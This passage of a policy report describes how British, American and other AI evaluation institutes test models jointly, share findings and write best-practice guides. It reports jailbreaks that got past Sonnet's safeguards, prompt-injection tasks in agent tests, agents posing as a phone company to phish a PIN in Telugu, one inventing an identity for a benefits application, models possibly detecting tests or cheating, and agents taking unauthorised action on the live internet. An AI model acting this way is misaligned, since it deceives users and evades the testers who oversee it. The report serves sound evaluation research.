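The two institutes got conflicting hacking results for both models. o1 scored ten points above the best comparison model in the American test and ten points below it in the British one. This is partly because the numbers are small. Ten points on the American test is only four challenges, and o1's lead came largely from three cryptography problems that no other model solved. Sonnet missed the top score on that test by one challenge. The version of o1 that the institutes received also had trouble using software tools, so the testers adjusted their set-up to help it recover from errors. A better-tuned version might have scored higher. A government that saw only one institute's hacking results could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

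Both institutes got past Sonnet's safeguards using jailbreaks, which are inputs that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse. The American institute succeeded in most cases with jailbreaks that were already public, and the British institute succeeded routinely with both public and private ones.

In biology, the institutes published only American results. Sonnet scored well below human experts on most of the multiple-choice questions, but it sometimes beat them when the testers gave it specialist biology software. Similar software also improved o1's performance. AISI withheld its own findings both times, though it may have shared them with the Americans privately.

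The institutes worked on some of the same models again in 2025. Anthropic reported in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that each had tested several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, a system that detects and blocks jailbreaks, before the company deployed models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic said their findings helped it strengthen its defences. Each institute had its own agreement with the company, so they worked in parallel more than jointly.

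Their joint assessment of Kimi K3 followed in July 2026. They can easily agree to assess a Chinese model because the work fits the American institute's mandate and puts no American company's secrets at risk.

By then the two governments had revised the terms in the Technology Prosperity Deal, which they signed in September 2025. The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) says the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the institutes' partnership. The partnership now focuses on measurement and standards, understanding the most advanced models, and exchanging staff. The White House's summary does not mention joint tests.

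### What a partner needs and what an attacker could use

AISI's unpublished biology results are one example of how hard it is to share sensitive findings in a form that partners can check. To judge a result, a partner needs to know which version of a model the testers used, whether its safeguards were on, how they scored the answers and how uncertain the score is. To repeat the test, the partner also needs the questions and prompts, but those could help an attacker or make the test unreliable for future models.

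*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposed that the two institutes share some categories of information with the Network, withhold others and decide on the rest case by case. In July 2026, Canada's institute described how this could work in practice. Its paper *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by ISED, the innovation ministry that houses the institute, argued for openness by default, with "selective disclosure" of dangerous details.

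The Canadians want evaluators to publish a test's purpose and method, the model's version and settings, the limits of the result and any ties to the developer. They also want almost every score to come with a confidence interval, the range in which scores would probably fall if the testers used a different set of similar questions. In their example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, so a rival that scores 87% may be no better. The same calculation gives o1's 45% on the American hacking test an interval of roughly 31% to 60%, and the best comparison model's 35% an interval of about 22% to 50%. The two intervals overlap heavily, but o1 also solved every challenge that any other model solved, which is some evidence that it really was ahead on that test.

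The material the institute would keep from the public includes test data with dangerous contents, such as questions and answers about making weapons. Instead of publishing this data, evaluators can explain how they built and checked it, perhaps with harmless artificial examples. The institute would also withhold any detail of a successful jailbreak that would help someone repeat it.

The last thing to hold back is a large part of the test questions, even harmless ones. Published questions can end up in the training data of later models, which then score well because they have seen the test. Evaluators can detect some of this contamination by comparing a model's score on published questions with its score on hidden ones. But hiding a few questions is not enough, because a developer can generate similar questions from the published ones and train on those. Evaluators still disagree about how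 much to hold back.

What evaluators disclose also depends on the audience. The public gets enough to understand the result, while trusted bodies such as other Network members can receive more sensitive material under suitable controls. Developers may need the full details of a weakness, such as a jailbreak, to fix it. But they are also best placed to train on the hidden test questions, so an institute probably has to separate the jailbreaks from the questions before it reports back.

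UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) calls the Canadian post "a case for maximum transparency", though the Canadians would hold back more than this suggests. Their approach is sensible, but it leaves some difficult decisions to each institute, including who decides whether a foreign body is trustworthy and how soon a partner should hear about a serious danger. The governments and companies that promised rapid alerts in Paris in November 2026 have started to address the second question.

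### Classified findings and the Five Eyes

Britain and Canada can send their most sensitive findings through the Five Eyes because their security agencies already exchange secrets there. This saves them from building a new system, but only four of the Network's ten members belong to the alliance. A classified warning could therefore reach New Zealand, which is not in the Network, without ever reaching Japan's institute. Norway is outside both groups, and its statement with Britain provides for the two countries' cybersecurity authorities to handle such exchanges.

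The Five Eyes have also given public advice about AI. On 22 June 2026 the heads of six cybersecurity agencies, two of them American, signed the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement on the AI shift*. They thought frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform attack and defence within months. They urged business leaders to take unnecessary systems offline, install security updates faster, deal with outdated software, limit access to critical systems and prepare for breaches. They also advised defenders to use AI, for example to find weaknesses earlier.

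The agencies acknowledged that their practical advice was not new. They named no model and published no test results, so readers had to trust their judgment that the matter was urgent. This is still a reasonable way to share a sensitive conclusion, because a company can install updates without knowing which model worried the agencies.

American policy made the advice to use AI harder to follow. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the June export controls on Anthropic's models also covered cyber defenders from partner countries. The controls were still in force when the American agencies signed the statement, and the Commerce Department lifted them just over a week later.

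### How these agreements fail

A change of government is the obvious danger, since a new minister can ignore a non-binding agreement without legal consequences. The British-Canadian partnership has so far survived changes of prime minister in both countries since May 2024, including two in Britain, and the new leaders renewed it. The British-American partnership also survived, but the Trump administration changed its purpose.

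That partnership then became part of a trade dispute. The Technology Prosperity Deal also covered nuclear energy and quantum computing, and technology companies announced £31 billion of investment alongside it. Kirkwood (2026) writes in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* that the deal stalled almost immediately over British restrictions on American farm products, online safety rules and the Digital Services Tax. The tax takes 2% of what large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users. Talks restarted in February 2026, but the two sides had not settled the tax or the online safety rules by late October.

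None of those disputes was about testing AI models. The institutes kept working together anyway, as their work on Kimi K3 shows. This was probably because their staff already knew each other and could compare results without a finished trade deal. Two governments that want their institutes to work together would still do better to keep the agreement separate from trade.

Funding is another weakness of these agreements. Australia and Canada ruled out payments between them, and Britain and Norway made their cooperation subject to available resources. Each institute therefore pays for joint work from a budget that its government can cut without breaking the agreement. Canada is investing $50 million to expand its institute, according to ISED's *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency*. That should give the institute's staff more time for foreign partners, but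 the announced terms of its partnership with Britain reserve none of the money for joint projects.

Dependence on the other country's companies did the most damage in 2026. When the White House asked developers in September to temporarily withhold new models from AISI, the 2024 memorandum was little help to Britain because it only stated what the institutes intended to do.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI is well placed to act as an honest broker on technical questions, partly because it belongs to neither AI superpower. That independence may make its findings more credible abroad, but it also allows the country with most of the leading developers to cut it off.

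AISI's partners share this risk. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, the British technology secretary at the time, said that many countries wanted to learn from AISI after it tested Claude Mythos, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). More agreements with Britain do not protect AISI's partners if it loses early access to such models. Canada's institute has a little protection from its own memorandum with Cohere, a Canadian developer. The US government has less say over Cohere's models, but they are also less capable than the American models that worry governments most.

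## Running a network of institutes

The Network lets its ten members agree on testing methods once. If they relied on agreements between pairs of governments, they would need 45 to connect every member, and each pair could still choose its own methods. The Network cannot make members follow what they agree, so it will last only as long as they find it useful, and losing the United States would weaken it most.

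### From Seoul to San Francisco

The Network began with the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), in which ten countries and the European Union declared a "shared ambition" to develop a network that would speed up the science of AI safety. They listed steps they "may" take, such as sharing information about what models can do, monitoring safety incidents, and creating tests and datasets together, but they set no deadlines and made nobody responsible for any of it.

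The Network's expected membership changed before it first met. Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul and looked like future members, but they are represented only through the European Union. According to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, the US secretaries of state and commerce announced in September that Kenya would be the tenth member. The other nine were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

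The United States hosted the launch in San Francisco that November, and its institute became the first chair. NIST's fact sheet on the launch announced more than $11 million for research on the risks of synthetic content, such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse and fake voices used for fraud. The total was made up of separate commitments rather than a common fund. South Korea, for instance, pledged $1.8 million a year to research through its own institute, and the Knight Foundation, an American charity, offered $3 million for scholarship on the subject.

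The members also agreed that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. Few governments would object to these criteria, and the members left the harder work of putting them into practice for later.

### A forum without powers

The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes describes the Network as "a forum that brings together technical expertise". The statement contains no voting rules and gives the Network no budget or authority over its members. Before the launch, CSIS had pointed out that the Seoul Statement did not mention leadership or voting, so by default the members would decide by consensus or opt in to each project. The members planned to discuss governance in San Francisco, but any rules they agreed on are not in the mission statement.

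Neither the mission statement nor the Network's later announcements explain how a country can join. A government that wants to join, such as one that has just set up an institute, therefore has no published standard to meet and no application to fill in. The Network had the same ten members in July 2026 as at its launch.

Members do most of their work between meetings but use the meetings to settle things in person. CSIS recommended meeting about every six months, and the Network has roughly done so.

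| Meeting | Held beside | What the Network published or decided around it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| San Francisco, November 2024 | – | Mission statement, principles for risk assessment, results of the first joint test |
| Vancouver, July 2025 | International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) | Research agenda on AI-generated content, results of the third joint test |
| San Diego, December 2025 | NeurIPS, another large AI research conference | New name, British coordinator, groundwork for the consensus statement |
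| Seoul, July 2026 | ICML | First best-practice document, agents as a priority for the next ones |

The members also arranged to meet at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. One advantage of research conferences over summits is that the academics and company researchers the members want to consult are already there. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources listed representatives of nine of the ten members in Vancouver, all except Kenya.

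Britain became the Network's coordinator in December 2025. The job gives it no authority over the other members, but it includes leading the work on best-practice documents in 2026, and whoever writes the first draft has a good deal of influence over the final one. CSIS had argued that the members that contribute the most time, money and expertise should lead. Britain was an obvious choice on that basis, since its institute has the largest technical staff of those that publish their numbers. The announcements do not name a successor.

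### Why the Network dropped "safety" from its name

Hersey and Yoo (2025), reporters at the regulatory news service MLex, revealed the new name on 8 December 2025 after seeing a draft document. The next day, the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* said the name had changed because the Network's priorities were evolving so that the science of measurement could keep pace with AI. The announcement presents public trust as the way to get more people to use AI. It uses the word "safety" only in the Network's old name and never uses the word "risk".

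Critics see such changes as part of a retreat. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of testing AI by its behaviour, lists the renaming of the British and American institutes and the summits' move from "Safety" to "Action" to "Impact". It acknowledges that each change had its own cause, but finds that they all move away from checking for catastrophic risks before release. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on weaknesses in AI governance, argues that the Network "has frayed" because the United States withdrew from joint testing, leaving the Network's coordination "increasingly nominal".

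The United States still seems interested in the Network. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what all ten members did in the Network's three published joint tests, and reports that the United States did not take part in the third, in July 2025. But American officials attended the Vancouver meeting that same month, hosted the San Diego meeting in December, and supplied much of the material for the two documents that followed. The United States also has a reason to stay, since NIST says that US CAISI will use the Network to "advocate for U.S. interests".

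The broader criticism, that the Network has turned away from risk, is also partly right. The official account is accurate but incomplete. The Network had worked on testing methods from the beginning, and the new name describes that work well. But before the renaming, its members also raised money for research on synthetic content, wrote a research agenda on the subject, agreed on principles for risk assessment and tested models together three times. Since then, its main products have been two documents on how to measure, and Adan and colleagues found no later joint test. The Network's work seems to have narrowed, although this began before the name changed, and individual institutes still study dangerous capabilities under their own names.

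It is unclear how far the United States caused the Network to drop "safety" from its name. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, attributes a wider turn from AI's risks to its benefits in international forums chiefly to the Trump administration's influence, along with geopolitical competition and pressure from industry. Changes within the United States fit this account. The American institute dropped "safety" from its name six months before the Network did, and the industry consortium that works with NIST dropped it about six months after the Network, when it took up AI innovation and adoption as goals, according to The National (2026). But Britain had already removed the word from its own institute's name, and the official statements do not mention an American request. The most likely explanation is that all ten governments, including one that no longer wanted to belong to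 a network of "safety" institutes, could accept a name about measurement.

### The eight points of consensus

On 13 February 2026 the Network published what its members had agreed since San Diego, in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. There are eight points:

1. Decide what an evaluation is for before designing or running it.
2. Explain the methods and choices well enough for others to repeat the work.
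3. Choose between testing a model's best performance and its performance in ordinary use, and set up the test accordingly.
4. Check the quality of the results, for instance by reading transcripts, even when money is short.
5. Describe each evaluation separately in the report.
6. Write the main findings so that non-specialists can understand them.
7. Give estimates of uncertainty and make the test conditions realistic.
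8. Consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently in each.

Most of the eight points are ordinary scientific practice, and an institute could agree to all of them without changing much. They still help a government interpret conflicting results. When the British and American institutes disagreed about o1's hacking ability in 2024, for example, a reader needed to know how each had set up its test before deciding what to believe.

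In the Network's third joint test, the software that graded the models' answers was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, according to Adan and colleagues. An institute that relied on the automatic scores in those languages could have judged a model safer or more dangerous than it was.

The members also published five questions on which they had not agreed. By July, three members had written papers in response, which UK AISI summarised.

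| Open question | Answer proposed by a member |
| --- | --- |
| Should evaluators use a risk model, meaning a theory of how the thing they measure could lead to real harm? | – |
| What should evaluators prioritise when resources are limited? | France: start with the decision that the test will inform, and run light tests before expensive ones |
| What information should they share? | Canada: be open by default but withhold dangerous details |
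| How flexible should templates for reports be? | – |
| How should they test a whole AI system, meaning a model together with the software and tools around it? | Singapore: build realistic test settings, and score how the system reached its result as well as the result |

France's answer is the most practical for a new institute. The institute can postpone a test if no possible result would change what a minister does next.

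The question about risk models is the most revealing because the members said in November 2024 that they would build a shared scientific basis for assessing risks. Fifteen months later they could not agree on whether evaluators need a theory of how harm happens. There is a reasonable case against always requiring one, since some evaluations, such as comparing models on a public science exam, may not measure risk at all. But an institute that tests whether models can help people make biological weapons will struggle to explain what a high score means without such a theory.

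### The best-practice document, step by step

The second product, *Best Practice*, is much more detailed. Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed it in July 2026. It is a guide for third-party evaluators, who test models they did not build. It covers automated evaluations, in which software, often another language model, grades the answers. The guide assumes that evaluators will use existing tests rather than write their own.

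Evaluators first write down why they are testing and exactly what they want to measure. "The ability to answer graduate-level science questions" is specific enough to check a test against, whereas "scientific ability" is too vague. They then look through public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, and read some of the questions where possible. One recommendation is to check whether a benchmark is saturated, meaning that the best models all score too highly for it to distinguish between them. AISI's Zero Energy hacking test is already close to saturated.

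At this stage evaluators also decide whether to grade answers with software. If they automate too readily, they can end up measuring whatever is easy to mark instead of what they care about. Those who automate should compare the software's marks with human marks on a representative sample of answers.

According to the guide, evaluators comparing models should always grade every model's answers by the same criteria and with the same grader, but they do not always have to give every model the same prompt. The prompt has to stay fixed if the aim is to compare how models respond to it. If the aim is to find out what each model can do at its best, evaluators can adapt the prompt to each model, because a prompt that works well for one can make another look weaker than it is.

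Finding a model's best performance takes capability elicitation, in which evaluators try different prompts and settings. The danger is that they adjust these until the model does well on the very questions they are going to report. The guide calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. To avoid it, evaluators should divide the questions into three separate sets:

- an exploratory set of about two to five questions, for trying things out by hand
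- a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the questions, for choosing the prompts and settings
- an evaluation set, typically 20–30%, which nobody looks at until the tuning is over and which alone produces the reported score

With a 200-question benchmark, an evaluator might explore with 4 questions, tune with 150 and report results on the remaining 46. This keeps tuning from inflating the reported score but makes the score less precise. A score of about 70% has a margin of error of roughly 13 percentage points either way on 46 questions, compared with about 6 points on all 200. According to a footnote in *Best Practice*, these proportions are only a rule of thumb, and evaluators with a very large set of questions can tune on a smaller share. Institutes with small private tests, which are common in sensitive fields, can't do this as easily.

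Evaluators also have to record settings that a reader might overlook, such as the number of attempts a model gets at each problem. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem on each independent try, it has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in five. One institute could report 30% and another 83% for the same model, and both would be correct. Evaluators have to record which company hosts the model too, because different hosts may run the same model in ways that change what it can do.

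Evaluators should first run the test on a few questions to catch faults before they spend money on the full version. They should log everything the model received and produced, along with the model version, host, settings and exact version of the test code. They should also label each log as coming from a trial or the final run. These records are needed to work out later why two results differ.

The last step is to check for results that are wrong for reasons the average score does not show. The guide advises evaluators to read transcripts, especially of failures and oddities. A model may have misunderstood the instructions, refused without saying so, or cheated, for example by finding the answers online. It may also behave differently because it has detected the test. Evaluators should report any sign of this, but a model may have detected the test without mentioning it.

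The guide's precautions against cheating include turning off internet access unless the test needs it. UK AISI announced the guide on 23 July 2026 and two days later began the cyber evaluation in which AI agents took unauthorised action on the live internet. The guide would not strictly have prevented this, because it does not fully cover agents and AISI then considered an internet connection normal for such tests. Still, the institute coordinating the work on best practice had a serious accident of a kind that turning off internet access could have stopped, which suggests that agreeing on good practice is easier than changing habits.

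### How much of it is American

The guide relies heavily on an American document, NIST AI 800-2, and refers readers to it for detail at almost every step. US CAISI released that document as a draft on 30 January 2026, two weeks before the Network's consensus statement, and invited comments until the end of March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The Network's guide covers the first two, adds advice on elicitation for outside testers, and excludes the interpretation of results.

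The other members benefit from US CAISI's work with the leading American developers, and those companies are more likely to accept methods that their own government helped to write. But American influence also means that the Network's first standard starts from the priorities of a government that wants to limit foreign regulation of its companies. The guide contains nothing that obviously favours those companies, and its advice on hidden test questions and cheating would hinder a developer that wanted to make its model look better than it is.

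The Network's guide could gain legal influence through the EU. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which helps companies comply with the AI Act, requires their evaluations to be valid and reproducible, and the guide offers practical ways to meet that requirement. CSIS foresaw something like this in 2024, when it advised the United States to join the EU in discussions because European rules would mostly affect American companies.

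### What the Network has to decide next

The oldest unsettled question is who can join the network. CSIS favoured admitting more countries if they first showed that they had enough expertise to contribute. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, proposed two tiers of membership. Countries with established institutes would make the decisions, and associate members would get some of the shared resources.

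Something like these tiers already exists inside the Network. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes that led each joint test also ran the models. Kenya progressed from marking up answers to writing new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but there is no record of it running a model in any of the tests. There is no record of Canada running one either, and Canada is a rich country, so a lack of money cannot be the whole explanation. The records do not show whether either country wanted a different role. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work.

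That would probably do more for the Network than adding members would. A new member that only translates questions does little to help anyone check a result. India is the strongest case for expansion. It has an institute, and when the Network tested models in Hindi and Telugu, no Indian institute was involved and the automatic grading was poor.

The members also have to decide whether to go beyond measurement and discuss risk thresholds, the points at which a model is dangerous enough that its developer should add protections or hold it back. IAPS suggested early on that the members work on companies' safety frameworks, the documents in which developers set such thresholds for themselves, because there was little agreement on what the frameworks should contain. Two institutes that follow the Network's guide can currently produce comparable scores and still disagree about whether a score is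 alarming.

The institutes have good reasons to be cautious about setting thresholds. Most of them are not regulators and have no mandate to do so, and a debate about thresholds could drive the United States away. As a compromise, members could agree on which tests and settings a threshold should refer to and let each government choose the level. They would still have to settle the question about risk models, because they would need to say which harm each test is supposed to warn of.

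AI agents are a more urgent subject and the least controversial one. UK AISI says they will get particular attention in the next best-practice documents. The first guide leaves most of the special problems of testing agents to other publications, including the American draft. It also excludes tests of whether safeguards work and of how a model tends to behave. Yet the most worrying results of 2026, from the hacking tests to the simulated attacks on open-source software, came from agents. The members took about seven months after San Diego to produce a guide for the simpler kind of test. If they write one for agents at that pace, the agents it describes will probably be out of date by the time they finish, so they would do well to publish it in parts. NIST plans more guidelines for other types of evaluation, and if it again finishes first, the Network's next document may also start from an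 American draft.

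## Testing a model together

The Network's members learned much of what they now recommend by testing models together. They have published three joint exercises, in which several institutes tested the same models and compared their methods. These took place after the models' release, unlike the tests that Britain and the United States ran on Claude and o1, and the institutes did not mean the results to show whether a model was safe. The models are now several generations old, so their scores are out of date. The testers' mistakes are more useful to know about, because other institutes could easily repeat them.

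| Exercise | Led by | Models | What the institutes tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | Maths problems, reading comprehension, ability in 14 languages |
| February 2025 | Singapore and Japan (languages), Britain (cybersecurity) | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Safeguards in ten languages, hacking tasks |
| July 2025 | Singapore (leaks and fraud), Britain (cybersecurity) | Anonymous: two in each strand, plus two as judges | Agents' behaviour in nine languages, 119 hacking tasks |

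### November 2024: three institutes, one model

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the pilot on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They picked public benchmarks that good models had probably already mastered, because they wanted to learn how to test together rather than to assess Llama. They used two evaluation platforms, the British institute's Inspect and Singapore's open-source toolkit Moonshot, to see how well their tools worked together.

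The first benchmark, GSM8K, consists of school-level maths problems. All three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. Their scores still differed by more than five percentage points. The teams then shared their code and read the transcripts together (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). They traced the difference to how the software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how long the model's reasoning could be. After they fixed both, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to Britain's 94.8% and America's 96.4%.

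The fix removed more than 60% of the errors Singapore had first counted. An institute working alone might never have noticed them, because 90% is a believable score for a good model. This is probably the best argument for joint testing to come out of the exercises.

On the second benchmark, SQuAD2.0, the model had to answer questions about a passage and recognise when the passage did not contain the answer. The Americans wrote detailed instructions, asked the model to reason first and got a score of 82.7. Singapore gave basic instructions with four examples and got 77.5, while Britain gave basic instructions with no examples and got 73.3. The American score was closer to the best the model could do, and the British one was closer to what it does with little help, so nobody had made a mistake this time. A government that compared the two scores without knowing how the instructions differed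 could easily have thought that one institute was wrong.

The American institute also ran a benchmark in 14 languages. Llama did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili. All the worked examples were in English, which may have widened the gap. The members concluded that native speakers should help with such tests.

### February 2025: ten languages

The second exercise followed that advice. In *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) describe how the members translated 699 English prompts from three public datasets into nine other languages, though some languages got only part of the set. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. Singapore ran them on Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, and on Google's Gemma 2 27B. A third model then labelled each answer as acceptable or unacceptable,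 and people at the institutes checked the labels in the languages they knew.

Human reviewers judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Other languages mostly scored slightly below English, and none fell more than about 10 to 15 points below it. Protection against jailbreaks was weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models responded acceptably to jailbreak attempts only about half the time. On privacy, however, English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

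Developers have taken some notice of this work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, cites the exercise in its brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) when discussing how safeguards can weaken outside English.

The other half of the exercise tested Mistral Large on hacking. It used Cybench, a public set of 40 professional-level challenges, and an internal French benchmark. Japan and South Korea translated both to find out whether the model was worse at hacking in another language. Britain made 800 test runs on Cybench and 130,000 on the French benchmark. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes this set-up but gives no scores. Its most practical lesson is to agree on prompts before testing starts, which spared the members much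 of the reconciling they had done in November.

### July 2025: agents

The third and largest exercise tested AI agents. Every member except the United States took part, although the cybersecurity strand used US CAISI's version of Cybench. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is the full report.

In Singapore's strand, two agents worked through 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools such as email and file search. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the user asked for something harmless, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to send private data or money to someone else, an attack called prompt injection. In the remaining tasks, nobody meant any harm, but a careless agent could still leak sensitive information. For example, a user might ask the agent to post a list of tweets, one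 of which contained a password.

The stronger agent passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the weaker one about 23%. Not every failure involved dangerous behavior, although these figures look alarming beside the February results. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or couldn't work the tools, and in English about 30% of the harmless tasks ended in technical failures. Some failures were real safety problems. In Telugu, both agents posed as a mobile phone company and asked a customer to reset a payment PIN through a fake link, which they refused to do in English.

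Britain led the cybersecurity strand. It ran the tests with Australia and the EU AI Office, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). They tested two open-weight models on Cybench and on Intercode, an easier set of 79 tasks, changing one setting at a time. In one set of runs, the better model solved 67.5% of Intercode but only 10.5% of Cybench. The choice of benchmark affected success more than anything else they varied. By late 2026 the best models were breaking into AISI's whole simulated networks, so these scores are badly out of date, but the effects of the settings are still worth knowing.

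### How to run the next exercise

**Choosing risks and tasks.** Many of the risks agents pose have few public benchmarks, so a group that wants to test agents will have to adapt tasks or write its own. In the third exercise, the institutes turned chat questions into instructions, changing "how can I do this" to "do this for me". Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud.

The institutes used simulated tools to avoid doing real damage, but this made the tests less realistic. Agents often used search commands that work on the real GitHub but not in the simulated version. Some agents also identified their environment as a simulation. One made up an identity and used it to apply for a social security number, while writing that it was "crucial to use such simulations responsibly and ethically". Because the agent had identified the simulation, it is hard to know what it would have done with a real application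 form.

The group should also agree on what counts as a pass for each ambiguous task before anyone runs it. For instance, annotators could reasonably disagree about whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

Prompts were usually translated by machine and then corrected by a native speaker, sometimes with a second speaker reviewing the result. Machine translations into Cantonese needed heavy editing because Mandarin kept appearing in them. Differences between countries can make a test invalid even when the translation is correct. One February prompt concerned the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the people grading the Cantonese answers applied Canadian law, under which the copyright had expired.

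Agents make translation harder because their tools are written in code. The Canadian translators put names into Telugu script in both the tasks and the tools, but the agents sometimes converted them back into English. When they did, the tool found no match and the task failed.

Technical failures can make a model look safer than it is. Both agents did better in Farsi than in English when the user was harmless, even if there was a hidden malicious instruction. The Canadian team suspected that the agents were simply worse at following hidden instructions in Farsi, and predicted that they would become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable. An institute that tests a model in a language it handles poorly should therefore report how often the model failed for technical reasons.

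**Fixing the settings.** The institutes learned in the pilot to agree on settings in advance, but the same settings can affect two models differently. Temperature controls how random a model's output is. When the testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15 on Intercode, one model's average score fell by about 39%, while the other's changed much less. The second model had additional settings that kept it from choosing unlikely words, which may explain the difference. A quick trial on a few typical tasks would reveal such differences before the main run.

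Testers can also misread what happens when a model reaches its limit on tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. One model reached the limit of 2.5 million tokens on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed, but doubling the limit barely helped because the model was mostly repeating itself. Both models were improving little by the time they reached one million tokens. The next group should find the point at which the models it is testing stop improving rather than reuse that number, since AISI has found that newer agents solve harder tasks when they get more computing power.

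The number of attempts also affects how reliable a score is. On about half of the Intercode tasks, a model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. The average became steadier over the first five attempts and hardly changed after that. The language tests in February and July ran each model only once in each language, so small gaps between languages mean little. With 156 tasks, a gap of two percentage points is about three tasks.

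Testers have to check that every task is possible. The instructions for one Intercode task gave the wrong name for a file, which directly caused four failures in ten attempts. Another task required downloading a file from a website the agents could not reach, and both models failed all ten times. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's.

The faults may have affected which tasks looked hard. An automated scan found failed internet connections in almost all of the roughly 40 tasks that agents usually failed, but in very few of the tasks they usually solved. The missing connection may have caused the failures, or agents may have tried the internet only once they were stuck. Finding out requires reading the transcripts. The testers thought an institute should consider leaving a task out of the score if a fault kept causing failures.

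People are hardest to replace in grading the answers, and the numbers below show why. The institutes used a judge model for speed and human annotators to check it. Each group needs to test the judge as carefully as it tests the other models.

An overall pass rate can hide large differences between types of task. When tested in French, for example, the stronger agent passed 92% of the leak tasks that contained a hidden instruction but only 31% of those in which the user was malicious. The French team therefore recommended reporting results separately for each type of task.

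Reports also need checking. The detailed results in Seah and colleagues' report show that Model E performs worse at high temperatures, but the report's list of key findings names Model F. UK AISI's official summary, *International joint testing exercise*, also names Model F. Several separate analyses in the report point to Model E, so the summary is probably wrong. The institutes hid the models' names to keep attention on the methods, but anonymous labels are easy to mix up, and outsiders can't use what they know about the models to correct the mistake.

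### When a model marks the answers

Japan's institute published a comparison of human and automated grading. The comparison included 25 English tasks in which a harmless request could lead a careless AI agent to leak private data.

| | First agent | Second agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pass rate according to people | 68% (17 tasks) | 28% (7 tasks) |
| Pass rate according to the judge model | 68% (17 tasks) | 72% (18 tasks) |

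The judge scored the two agents as about equally careful, but human graders found one of them much worse on the same tasks. On the tasks with hidden instructions, the judge made the opposite kind of error and passed the first agent only 26% of the time, while the human graders passed it 66% of the time.

The matching 68% does not prove that the judge was right about the first agent, because it may have passed a different set of 17 tasks. The institutes therefore also compared verdicts task by task:

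discrepancy rate = tasks on which the person and the judge disagreed ÷ tasks that the person was able to grade

Across the languages, one automated judge disagreed with humans about 23% of the time on average and the other about 28%, according to UK AISI. If a language had 150 gradable tasks, the better judge would disagree with a human on about 35 of them. The pass rate in Hindi was only about 3 points lower than in English, and this much disagreement could easily hide a real difference of that size or produce a false one.

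Judges did better in February, when they only had to assess written answers, but they still disagreed with people on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. The most common reason was that a model began with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one case, a user had a lock of a named man's hair and asked about DNA testing it. The model suggested getting legal advice but also explained what the test would need. The judge accepted the answer because of the warning, while the human annotator rejected it because the tone and detail seemed to encourage the user.

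Human verdicts are not perfectly reliable either. The Australian team passed the weaker agent on three of 25 harmless English tasks that could leak data (12%), while the Japanese team passed it on seven (28%). The Australian team attributed most of the failures to trouble with tools, and the two teams may have treated those cases differently.

The discrepancy rate depends on what each institute counts. Seah and colleagues give 41% as the highest rate for any language, but the Australian analysis of Mandarin reports 45% on fraud and 65% on leaks for one of the judges. The Australians attribute part of the high rate on leaks to answers that people could not grade, which the formula is supposed to exclude.

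Some improvements are easy to make. The original instructions told the judge to identify the type of task, although the testers already knew it. France's institute wrote a version that left out this question and asked whether the tools had worked. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the Network's best-practice guide, now tells evaluators to check automated marks against human ones on a sample of answers. The exercises suggest that evaluators should take a separate sample for each language and type of task, because a judge that is reliable on fraud tasks in English may be unreliable on leak tasks in Kiswahili.

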